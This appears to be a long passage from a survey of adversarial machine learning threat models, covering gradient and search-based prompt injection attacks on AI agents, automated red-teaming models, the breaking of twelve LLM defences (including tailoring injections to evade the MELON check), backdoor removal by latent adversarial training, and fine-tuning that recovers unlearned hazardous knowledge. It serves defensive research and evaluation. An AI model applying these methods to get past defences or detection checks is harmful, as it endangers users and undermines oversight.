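Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, measured how much the gradient contributes to GCG by comparing versions with and without it. They used both for prompt injection attacks on AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and banking software. One version chose its candidate replacements by gradient and the other chose them at random. Both then computed the loss for every candidate and kept the best.

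On Qwen3-4B, a small model with public parameters, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The test covered one model and two kinds of task, so the difference may not mean much. But if the gradient had guided the attack well, the random version should have done far worse. The random version still used the loss of each candidate, which an attacker with score access could compute, so the result suggests only that gradients add little to scores.

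Other work from 2026 also suggests that exact gradients help less than expected. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaced GCG's exact gradient with a prediction that takes less computation. The success rate stayed about the same, and the attack produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes in a given time wherever it succeeded at all. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, found that random local search matched GCG with the same amount of computation, and that bringing the loss closer to the attacker's real goal mattered more than gradient access.

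Hofer and colleagues also compared GCG with TAP, a label-only attack that searches in ordinary language. One language model writes candidate texts, another rates the target's response to each from 1 to 10, and the next round starts from the best candidates. The table shows results against Qwen3-4B on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action in a simulated environment.

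| Attack | Success rate, text written for one known task | Success rate, one text for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, with full access | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP, with GPT-5 writing the texts | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP, with GPT-5-mini writing the texts | 36.6% | 10.7% |

With GPT-5 writing the texts, TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG and took less time. A TAP run took 0.6 hours against GCG's 1.5 for a single task, and 2.4 hours against 21.9 for many tasks. These figures don't include the price of using GPT-5. With the weaker GPT-5-mini, TAP did worse than GCG when one text had to work for many tasks. The label-only attacker made up for not having the parameters by using a capable model's general knowledge of how to write persuasive instructions, much as the Square Attack's designers used general knowledge of image classifiers.

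An attacker with the parameters could also run TAP. GCG's results may be due more to GCG itself than to its use of gradients. Better algorithms of the same type are possible, and *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that design them.

Gradients also become useful again when a language model accepts pictures, because the attacker can then adjust pixel values in small steps, as with an image classifier. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys 65 works on models that combine text with other kinds of input, 58 of which involve images or video. Most still assumed a limited attacker, with 36 allowing black-box access and only 16 allowing white-box access.

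### Twelve defences

The broadest test of text attacks under different kinds of access is the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, which attacked 12 published defences. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs with a second model, and some rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The study allowed for white-box, score and label-only access, and for four families of attack:

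- gradient methods, represented by GCG;
- reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks and training rewards it for the ones that score well;
- search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts;
- human attackers.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work. Their success rate exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They used a gradient attack, GCG, against only one defence, where it succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning succeeded 98%. Despite this result, they call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that operate on text directly.

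The search attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario but rarely needed that many. The researchers ran it on four models, each with no defence and with seven different ones. Across these 32 combinations, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, and only once exceeded the limit of 100 that Grosse and colleagues suggest. These medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded. The search also needed a large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write every candidate. It was less successful on some combinations, such as those with GPT-5 Mini as the target, where it succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time.

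Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the target's written output and a score from 1 to 10 from another language model. Reporting only success or failure would have reduced this search to random guessing, and they did not find log-probability, the usual numerical measure, useful either. Scores from a language model are easy to inflate, however. In one of their reinforcement learning runs, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. In the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, only 52% of the attacks on Qwen3-4B that the judging model rated as successful had worked.

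Knowing how a defence worked sometimes helped an attacker more than knowing any parameters. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model was not told about the defence. Given a full description of it, the attacking model soon learned to write instructions that applied only in the first run, and success rose to 95%. The model could use the description because it was in words, whereas a gradient method would have needed someone to turn it into a new loss function.

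### People against automated attackers

With images, programs were much better than people at finding adversarial examples, but with early language models, people who experimented with wording regularly beat automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested this with a competition that had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios where both people and the search attack were tested, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

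That comparison favours people, since it sets the best of up to several hundred participants against a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. One succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The researchers expected several independent runs to improve the automated result considerably.

Automated attackers improved a great deal in 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, using about as much computation as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. GPT-Red learns by playing against a varied group of defending models that are learning to resist it. It can alter one tool result or a few unimportant files, and test drafts on its target a limited number of times. It sees the target's replies and often their token probabilities, but has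 no access to the target's gradients.

The researchers tested GPT-Red on scenarios from an earlier public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in that contest, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

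This does not directly reverse the 2025 result, because Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates, while Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a human success if anyone managed it. A large enough crowd might still find a successful attack in nearly every scenario. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may think of new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. But the general view in 2025 that people were the better attackers no longer holds for an average attempt on an already specified scenario.

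Part of the improvement came from letting the attacker learn from each reply. In a separate test, an untrained attacking model succeeded more often when each query built on the last than when it made the same number of independent attempts. Attackers built from language models also get better as AI advances in general. OpenAI gave this as a reason for training them when it described how it protects its Atlas browser. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini in the TAP experiments supports this.

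The same attacks are also useful for training defenders. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and GPT-Red then succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against it in the contest scenarios. All the human-written attacks from the contest failed too. But GPT-5.6 had already been trained on GPT-Red's style of attack, and the human attacks were static, so neither test measures how well it would resist a new kind of adaptive attacker. On particularly strong attacks and kinds of task that the researchers had kept out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time.

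### Goals without a formula

Even a perfect search needs a precisely defined goal. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move from image classifiers to language models has made the field's problems harder to define and to solve. Whereas an image attack succeeds if the label is wrong, a chatbot attack might succeed if the answer is harmful. Harm depends on context and people disagree about it, so there is no loss function for it.

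Researchers usually substitute something they can compute, such as the probability that the reply opens with a compliant phrase like "Sure, I can help", but a model can open that way and then refuse. They often use another language model to judge the full reply, and this judge also makes errors. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. An attack may also fool the judge along with the target. And if a defence blocks whatever the judge would call unsafe, it gets a perfect score by construction.

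The inputs have no natural limit either. A perturbation budget makes sense for image classifiers because the right answer depends on the picture. A chatbot should refuse to give certain information whatever the prompt, so the attacker may use nearly any text. Researchers must exclude trivial successes case by case, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text that the attacker already has. The likelihood filter of Boreiko and colleagues is one attempt to set a limit that a computer can check.

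Without a budget, researchers also can't catch faulty evaluations by checking that an attack succeeds once its budget is large enough. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automated attacks on language models already had unlimited freedom over the text and still often failed without considerable manual work.

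Closed models cause a separate problem because companies update them without notice and often patch them soon after someone reports an attack. If an attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has added a filter for that one attack. They may also be unable to repeat the original experiment.

Prompt injection helps separate these difficulties. Its goal is often easy to check, such as whether the agent sent an email, and Hofer and colleagues also gave GCG the target model's parameters. GCG still failed about three-quarters of the time, so the obstacle in this case was the search. An attacker who wants a harmful answer faces the same search without an exact goal. With image classifiers, the loss and the budget were already settled, and access was the main thing a realistic attacker lacked. With language models, at least as much of the difficulty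 comes from the goal and the search space, and obtaining the parameters removes neither problem.

Rando and colleagues record several views that differ from their own. One is that the problems seem harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones. Another is that preventing harmful answers could be simpler than making image classifiers robust, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply to the second view that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the model must never output and to test whether it complies.

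Others think that several layers of protection may make failures rare enough, even if no layer is reliable. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users but worry that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems. Some also think that newer models are already harder to attack, and GPT-5.6's results support this, at least for the attacks OpenAI tried. Rando and colleagues reply that attacks can fail more often on average while the worst attack still succeeds, and that a rare success matters more as models become more capable.

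### The call for measurable objectives

Rando and colleagues want each paper to state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. They accept an imprecise goal for the first purpose if the potential harm is clear. For the second, they recommend narrow, formal problems, similar to the small-perturbation problem for images.

Schwinn and colleagues propose testing one easily recognised behaviour at a time, such as whether a model uses slurs when told to, instead of combining toxicity, copyright and dangerous knowledge in one score. They also propose comparing attack algorithms by how well they optimise a stated quantity, with no judge involved. In one proposed test, developers train a model to withhold a key unless its input contains a hidden trigger. Because the developers chose the trigger, they know that a successful attack exists and that the search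 is at fault if it fails. They can't know this when an attack on an ordinary chatbot fails. But if the trigger is as hard to guess as a lock's combination, even a very good algorithm will fail.

The main objection, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss themselves, is that simple problems may draw attention away from real attacks. An attacker has to get past all the filters and monitoring around a deployed chatbot. Some of the chatbot's weaknesses are also ones that nobody would have written into a benchmark. For example, people found that most leading models of the time answered harmful requests once they were rephrased in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Schwinn and colleagues therefore present their narrow problems as an addition to research on complete systems.

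They also favour models with public parameters, which anyone can test again later. They doubted that outsiders would keep breaking published defences for language models, as had happened with image models, because each attempt would take so much computation and human effort. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 such defences later the same year, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have more computing power than most academic groups.

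## Assuming a stronger attacker than the real one

Researchers who can't simulate a real attacker usually simulate a stronger one. They give the attacker white-box access and as much time as the attack needs, reasoning that a defence that survives will also survive attackers with less access or time. This way, they don't have to find out what real attackers know, and they can use gradients to search for attacks efficiently.

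### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual justification for assuming a stronger attacker is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from 1883 in cryptography that an encryption method can be public as long as the key is secret. Cryptographers call the opposite approach, relying on a hidden design, "security through obscurity."

Carlini and colleagues allow the defender of a machine learning system to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and attackers cannot extract it with queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract that from the output they see to recover the vector.

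By these tests, a model's parameters are a poor secret, because replacing them means training a new model, and queries can reveal a lot about them (everything, if the model is linear). But the principle is about the design of a defence, while white-box access also includes the parameters. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set a lower minimum for a convincing threat model, in which the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. They also objected to artificial limits on the attacker's computation.

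Studying very strong attackers is also useful even if nobody is attacking. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so they would rarely reveal any difference between this system and one that never fails. Carlini and colleagues point out that a determined attacker searches for the failure directly, so an attack can reveal worst-case behaviour that random testing misses.

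### What a white-box result implies

Let W be the success rate of the best possible white-box attack on a model. Let R be the success rate of the best attack open to some real attacker who has less access and no extra powers, and let M be the success rate of the white-box attack that the researchers ran. Then

R ≤ W and M ≤ W.

Both follow because the best attack in a set is at least as good as the best attack in any of its subsets, but neither implies anything about how R compares with M.

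If researchers could show that even the best white-box attack rarely succeeds, they would know that any weaker attacker, including the real one, rarely succeeds either. But an experiment measures only the success rate of the attack the researchers tried. When that rate is low, the real attacker could still succeed often, because the researchers' attack may have been a bad one. A high rate refutes a claim of white-box robustness, but the real attacker may still almost never succeed if the attack depends on something they lack.

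### Defences that spoiled the gradient

All three quantities differed for thermometer encoding, a defence for image classifiers published in 2018. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Most small changes to the value leave the row unchanged, so an attacker has no useful gradient to follow.

The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked inputs with their correct labels. They also wrote a white-box attack to suit the encoding. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 8 levels out of 255, this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 80%. A transfer attack computed on an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 67%.

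Athalye and colleagues took this as evidence that the white-box attack had got stuck. Their attack ran the model normally on the forward pass but replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth ramp on the backward pass. This made the gradient slightly wrong, but a roughly correct direction is enough over many iterations. Accuracy fell to 30%. If every error counts as a success, M had been 20% when R was at least 33% and W at least 70%.

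Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding had made the classifier worse. It had weakened the attacks used in training, so the model never learned to resist stronger ones.

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined. All nine papers had appeared at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly, within each paper's own threat model.

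| What spoils the gradient | Change to the attack |
|---|---|
| Steps that have no useful derivative | Use a smooth approximation on the backward pass |
| Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long loop that processes the input repeatedly | Search only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged |

One team that proposed a randomised defence considered averaging over more random draws but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The team's strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy on pictures it had originally got right. Athalye and colleagues did the averaging and reduced that accuracy to zero.

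A black-box attack beating a white-box attack is one of several signs that a defence has spoiled the gradient. Another is a many-step attack failing to beat a one-step attack. A third is gradient search failing where 100,000 random guesses within the budget succeed. Athalye and colleagues warn that this list may not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of these signs may still have a spoiled gradient.

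Both defences whose claims survived used adversarial training. One was by Mądry and colleagues, who had already run all these checks. Not everyone learned the lesson, as Nasr and colleagues' attacks on language model defences showed in 2025.

### Attacks that no input need produce

Researchers can go further and give the attacker powers that no real attacker has. Gradients are a poor guide for changing text because an attacker can submit only whole tokens. But a language model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, vary continuously, so projected gradient descent works again if the attacker can change them directly. This is a relaxation of the original problem because some sets of activations can't result from any real input.

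Paul Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training to deal with triggers such as the factors of RSA-2048. It makes the adversary's job easier by requiring only a description of a bad input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives Christiano's two conditions for the descriptions. It must be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably under all of them, and if the model misbehaves under any, the adversary must be able to find such a description easily.

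These conditions conflict. A description like "an input that contains X" is fair, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is unfair because every model fails it by definition. Hubinger's version allows any description, and the adversary's score is roughly the probability that the situation arises in use multiplied by the probability that the model misbehaves if it does. Absurd situations therefore count for almost nothing. However, somebody has to estimate the probability of misbehavior in situations that nobody can create. Hubinger's proposal relies on tools for inspecting a model's internals, which would have to be good enough to catch a model that is trying to evade detection.

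Latent adversarial training, which attacks the activations, is a version that people can already run. Adam Jermyn discussed it in a 2022 post, *Latent Adversarial Training*, and Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested it on images and text. Split the model into a first part f, which turns an input x into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training finds the change δ that maximises

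L(g(f(x + δ)), y),

while latent adversarial training finds the δ that maximises

L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

In both cases δ has a size limit ε, and training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

Whether a model that resists the second attacker must also resist the first depends on ε. Suppose someone proved that no change to the activations within ε makes the model misbehave. The proof would cover an attack on the input only if that attack changes the activations by no more than ε. Slightly changing a few pixels might stay within that limit, but completely rewording a request might not. A larger ε covers more attacks, but once ε is large enough, the adversary can write in the activations of a different request, and no useful model could resist this. Casper and colleagues found the size limit hard to interpret and had no principled way to choose it.

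Nobody has such a proof for a large language model. Training uses gradient search, which may miss the worst change even within the limit. So latent adversarial training has no guarantee, and the evidence for it is experimental.

### What latent adversarial training has achieved

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, then continued training it on clean pictures with either latent or ordinary adversarial training. They tested the resulting classifiers on the backdoors and on 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained against. Latent training gave a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean pictures. Measured over the whole range of trade-offs, its improvement was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training for both the unfamiliar attacks and the backdoors triggered by a patch, but only 1.5% greater for backdoors triggered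 by a natural feature of the picture.

The advantage for a text classifier was about 1%. For a model that writes text, ordinary adversarial training removed backdoors better on one dataset, and latent training did better on another. Both methods strengthened the backdoors under some settings. Latent training was less predictable and took more work to set up, partly because the results depended on which layer the researchers attacked.

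Casper and colleagues' adversary only tried to push the model away from good answers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead had the adversary steer the model towards specific harmful answers, and trained the model to refuse anyway. It combined this with attacks on the vectors that represent the input tokens. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B.

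| Attack | Original model | Refusal training alone | With attacks on internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's reply for it | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

The relaxation also saved computation. An earlier method, R2D2, trains against text suffixes that GCG computes, so it has to solve the hard search problem repeatedly. On Llama 2, the latent method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) further reduces the computation that latent training needs, though so far only for classifiers built from language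 models.

Sheshadri and colleagues nevertheless found prompts by hand that got past their Llama 3 model. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers. The testers beat the combined results of six automated attacks by at least 19 percentage points on each of three defended models, one of which had latent adversarial training. They saw only the models' replies, whereas two of the automated attacks used gradients, but they could hold a conversation, whereas the automated attacks could send only one message. Neither attacker could do everything the other could, so R ≤ W does not apply to them.

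### Testers with more access than outsiders

Relaxations are also useful for testing a finished model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) borrows a rule from safety engineering that critical systems should be tested under stresses at least as extreme as any they will meet in use. A building, for example, has to bear several times its expected load. The paper proposes letting testers change a language model's activations or parameters, even if outsiders will only ever send it text.

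Testers need an advantage like this because they have less time than outsiders and are far fewer in number. A safety test before release may last weeks, while outsiders can keep trying for as long as the model is in use. Access can partly replace effort. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, attackers needed far fewer queries when they could see the model's reasoning.

Che and colleagues measured how much the extra access helps an attacker. They used eight unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, to make versions of Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology. They added a public version from earlier work, for a total of 65 models, and then tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks and six kinds of tampering. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions for four of the methods. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about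 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

TAR resisted best, but its models had trouble writing fluently.

The strongest form of tampering was fine-tuning, with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. With so little training, most of the recovery probably came from biology the model already knew, rather than biology it learned during fine-tuning. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

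On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack. Che and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with text attacks they had not chosen. These came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and only its staff on the project could see them. Fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of the worst that text attacks can do, but the exceptions show that it isn't an upper bound. All the models also came from one original model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

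An estimate that assumes a stronger attacker can far exceed what the real attacker achieves. For representation rerouting, the best text attack gained 2 percentage points and tampering gained 40. A company that offers this model only through a chat service could reasonably say that the known text attacks barely work, but not that the model has lost the knowledge, and releasing the parameters would be unwise. Milder forms of tampering, such as pruning or fine-tuning on unrelated text, were better for ranking models because their success tended to rise and fall with that of the text attacks. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict a model's worst result under text attacks, including tampering raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

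Anyone can tamper with a model whose parameters are public, so testing such a model against tampering doesn't assume a stronger attacker than the real one. Che and colleagues note that Meta did not report tampering tests before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3. Tools for running these tests have since improved. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 public models against nine tampering threats. They tuned each attack to each model, which reduces the risk that a model looks robust only because the attack had bad settings.

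More access helps only when the tester has a method that can use it. Gradients added little to the success of the GCG attack, but a few steps of fine-tuning recovered most of what unlearning had hidden. A tester with a week would probably gain more from permission to fine-tune a language model than from its gradients alone.

### Training against cheap attacks

Defenders often train on attacks that nobody could carry out, because realistic ones take too long to compute. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested in three domains whether this training protects against realistic attacks. Realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long as unrealistic ones. The widest gap was for Windows malware, where projected gradient descent produced a list of altered features in 0.002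 seconds, while an attack that edits the program and checks that it still runs took 45 seconds.

For text, the low-compute attack misspells words and the realistic one replaces them with synonyms. For botnet traffic (messages between hijacked computers), the low-compute attack isn't constrained by the rules of real traffic, while the realistic one is. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

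| Task | No such training | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

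Training on examples that are quick to generate thus gave full protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Generating up to four times as many of these examples did not help with text or malware. For malware, the researchers also tried an attack constrained by written rules about which feature combinations are possible. It was nearly as slow as the realistic attack, and training on it slightly lowered accuracy, to 75.8%.

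Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the changes each attack makes. In the botnet data, both attacks moved the features in nearly the same direction (an average cosine of 0.88 to 0.97). In the botnet dataset they examined most closely, both relied mainly on one feature, the number of bytes sent from a particular port. For malware, the average cosine was only 0.39. The changes to malware differed even more in size. The realistic attack moved malware 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless program, while projected gradient descent moved it 0.02 times that distance.

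The malware result shows why an unrealistic attacker isn't always stronger than a realistic one. Projected gradient descent could change features that can't be changed without breaking the program, but only by tiny amounts. The realistic attack made much larger changes, so resistance to projected gradient descent didn't imply resistance to the realistic attack.

Direction can't fully explain the results, because the text attacks were about as well aligned as the botnet attacks (0.89 and 0.92), yet low-compute training helped much less on text. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that synonyms reach a wider range of inputs than misspellings do. The perfect botnet scores may also overstate robustness, because the realistic botnet attack follows gradients, and a detector whose gradients mislead the attack could get the same score without being robust.

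### When preparing for the worst costs the defender

R ≤ W compares attackers against a fixed defence, so it doesn't determine which defence to choose. A defence that holds against the strongest attacker may be a bad choice if it is expensive and that attacker never appears.

In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) studied this in a simulation of ransomware spreading through a network of 50 computers. The defender is a machine learning model that learns by playing against an attacker that is also learning. The attacker targets the network rather than any machine learning model, and wins by controlling more than 80% of the computers. The defender sees alerts, some of them false, and can scan the network, protect a computer or restore it to a clean state. Restoring carries the largest penalty because it takes the computer out of service.

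Galinkin and colleagues trained one defender against an attacker that saw only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and another against an attacker that saw everything the defender saw. They tested both defenders 500 times against each kind of attacker, and against a scripted attacker that neither had trained against. The defender trained against the attacker that saw more did worse on average. It spent 42% of its actions on restoring computers, compared with 33% for the other defender, and the researchers attribute its poor results partly to overreacting to false alarms.

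Some of this drop in performance comes from the training method rather than from assuming a stronger attacker. Against the all-seeing attacker, the defender learned to keep its losses small and stopped looking for ways to win, and it did even worse in longer runs. A better learning algorithm might have found a strategy that copes with both attackers. Without such a strategy, the defender has to choose which attacker to train against, and in this simulation the more realistic attacker was the better choice.

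## Using surrogate models in place of the target

Researchers can also keep the attacker's access realistic by taking gradients from a different model. The attacker cannot see the target's internals but has full access to a surrogate model, so projected gradient descent works as usual on the surrogate. Whether the resulting adversarial input also fools the target depends on how similar the two models are.

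### From surrogate to target

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a surrogate, computes an adversarial example against it with white-box access, and submits that example to the target. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) describe commercial cloud services as the usual real-world targets.

In the earlier linear example, if the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's 60% of the time, an attacker who follows the surrogate's signs gets a fifth of the maximum shift without querying the target. An attacker with score access but no surrogate would have to try about 640 random patterns to do as well.

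A basic attack tends to exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares this to overfitting. The surrogate is like training data and the target is like test data, so techniques that help models generalise may also help attacks transfer. At each step, the paper's method averages the gradient over 20 points near the current image, which favours changes that don't depend on exact pixel values. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16 levels out of 255, it fooled eight other classifiers between 60% and 96% of the time, compared with 12% to 55% for an older method that used only momentum.

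Attackers can also use several surrogates at once. With surrogates f₁ to f_J and weights w₁ to w_J, they

maximise Σⱼ wⱼ L(fⱼ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A change that fools several models is more likely to exploit something they all share. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) uses altered images to get AI agents to ignore price limits. It reports success rates against GPT-4o of 13% or 16% with one surrogate, 41% with two and 45% with four.

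An attacker who can't query the target also doesn't know when to stop. Suya and colleagues found that attacks reached 100% success on the surrogate almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising long afterwards. But against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogate was still climbing. An attacker couldn't use the surrogate's predictions or loss to tell these two cases apart.

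### Adding queries

Hybrid attacks combine surrogates with queries to the target. Some use the surrogate so that they need fewer queries, either by starting the search from a transferred example or by taking search directions from the surrogate's gradients. Others use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate, for instance by training it further on the labels the target returns.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack called BASES that uses the replies to adjust the weights wⱼ in the formula above. With 20 surrogates, the attacker searches over 20 numbers instead of the 150,528 values in a typical picture. On 100 pictures, BASES changed the top label given by Google's Cloud Vision service 91% of the time, using an average of 2.9 queries per picture. TREMBA, an earlier hybrid attack, trains a generator on the surrogates to turn a short list of numbers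 into a perturbation, then searches over that list. It averaged about 8 queries per picture in a similar experiment.

Surrogates are so useful that comparing an attack that has them with one that doesn't can be misleading. The paper introducing ODS-RGF, a hybrid attack with four surrogates, reported that it beat the Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first tried a transfer attack on every picture, then ran the Square Attack only on those where the transfer attack failed.

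| Attack | Surrogates | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attack, then Square Attack | Four | 100% | 117 |

When both attacks had the same knowledge, the supposedly weaker one needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. ODS-RGF's reported advantage had come from the surrogates, which it used rather poorly.

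### What the attacker must already have

A transfer attack needs no access to the target, which makes it look realistic, but it assumes that the attacker has a similar model or the data to train one. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much each reply reveals, how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

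The most heavily studied transfer attacks use a ready-made surrogate trained on the same kind of data as the target. None of the 164 attacks assumed that the attacker has plenty of data but that it matches the target's data only partly or not at all, although Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. For example, someone attacking an unfamiliar medical classifier can easily download ImageNet but may be unable to get scans like those the classifier was trained on.

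They found another gap in research on targets that return scores for only their top few labels, as many commercial services do. Only one attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, was designed for this setting. Yet those few scores could be valuable. When attacks were limited to 10,000 queries and had to make the target output a chosen wrong label, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every score almost always succeeded.

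Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude from their survey that information about the training data or training process can make up for missing information about the model, making transfer attacks almost as potent as attacks that use information about the model. They suggest that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought.

However, an attacker who uses such information in place of access to the model still needs inside knowledge. The practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues gave third parties access to their training data about as rarely as to their models. The substitution helps an outsider mainly when the target's developers used public data or fine-tuned a public model, as many do.

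An attacker without suitable data could try to copy the target by querying it. Suya and colleagues discuss methods that generate their own inputs and train a surrogate on the target's outputs. These methods can require many queries, and one they cite used at least four million for models trained on CIFAR-10's small images. The attacker would need to make these queries only once per target, but four million is far above the query limits that most practitioners reported.

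### Defended targets

Most of the successes above were against undefended models. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, with a budget of 4 levels out of 255. The success rate of LGV, a transfer attack, fell from 90% on the ordinary model to 3% on the adversarially trained one. BASES fell from 81% to 3%, and TREMBA from 90% to 4%.

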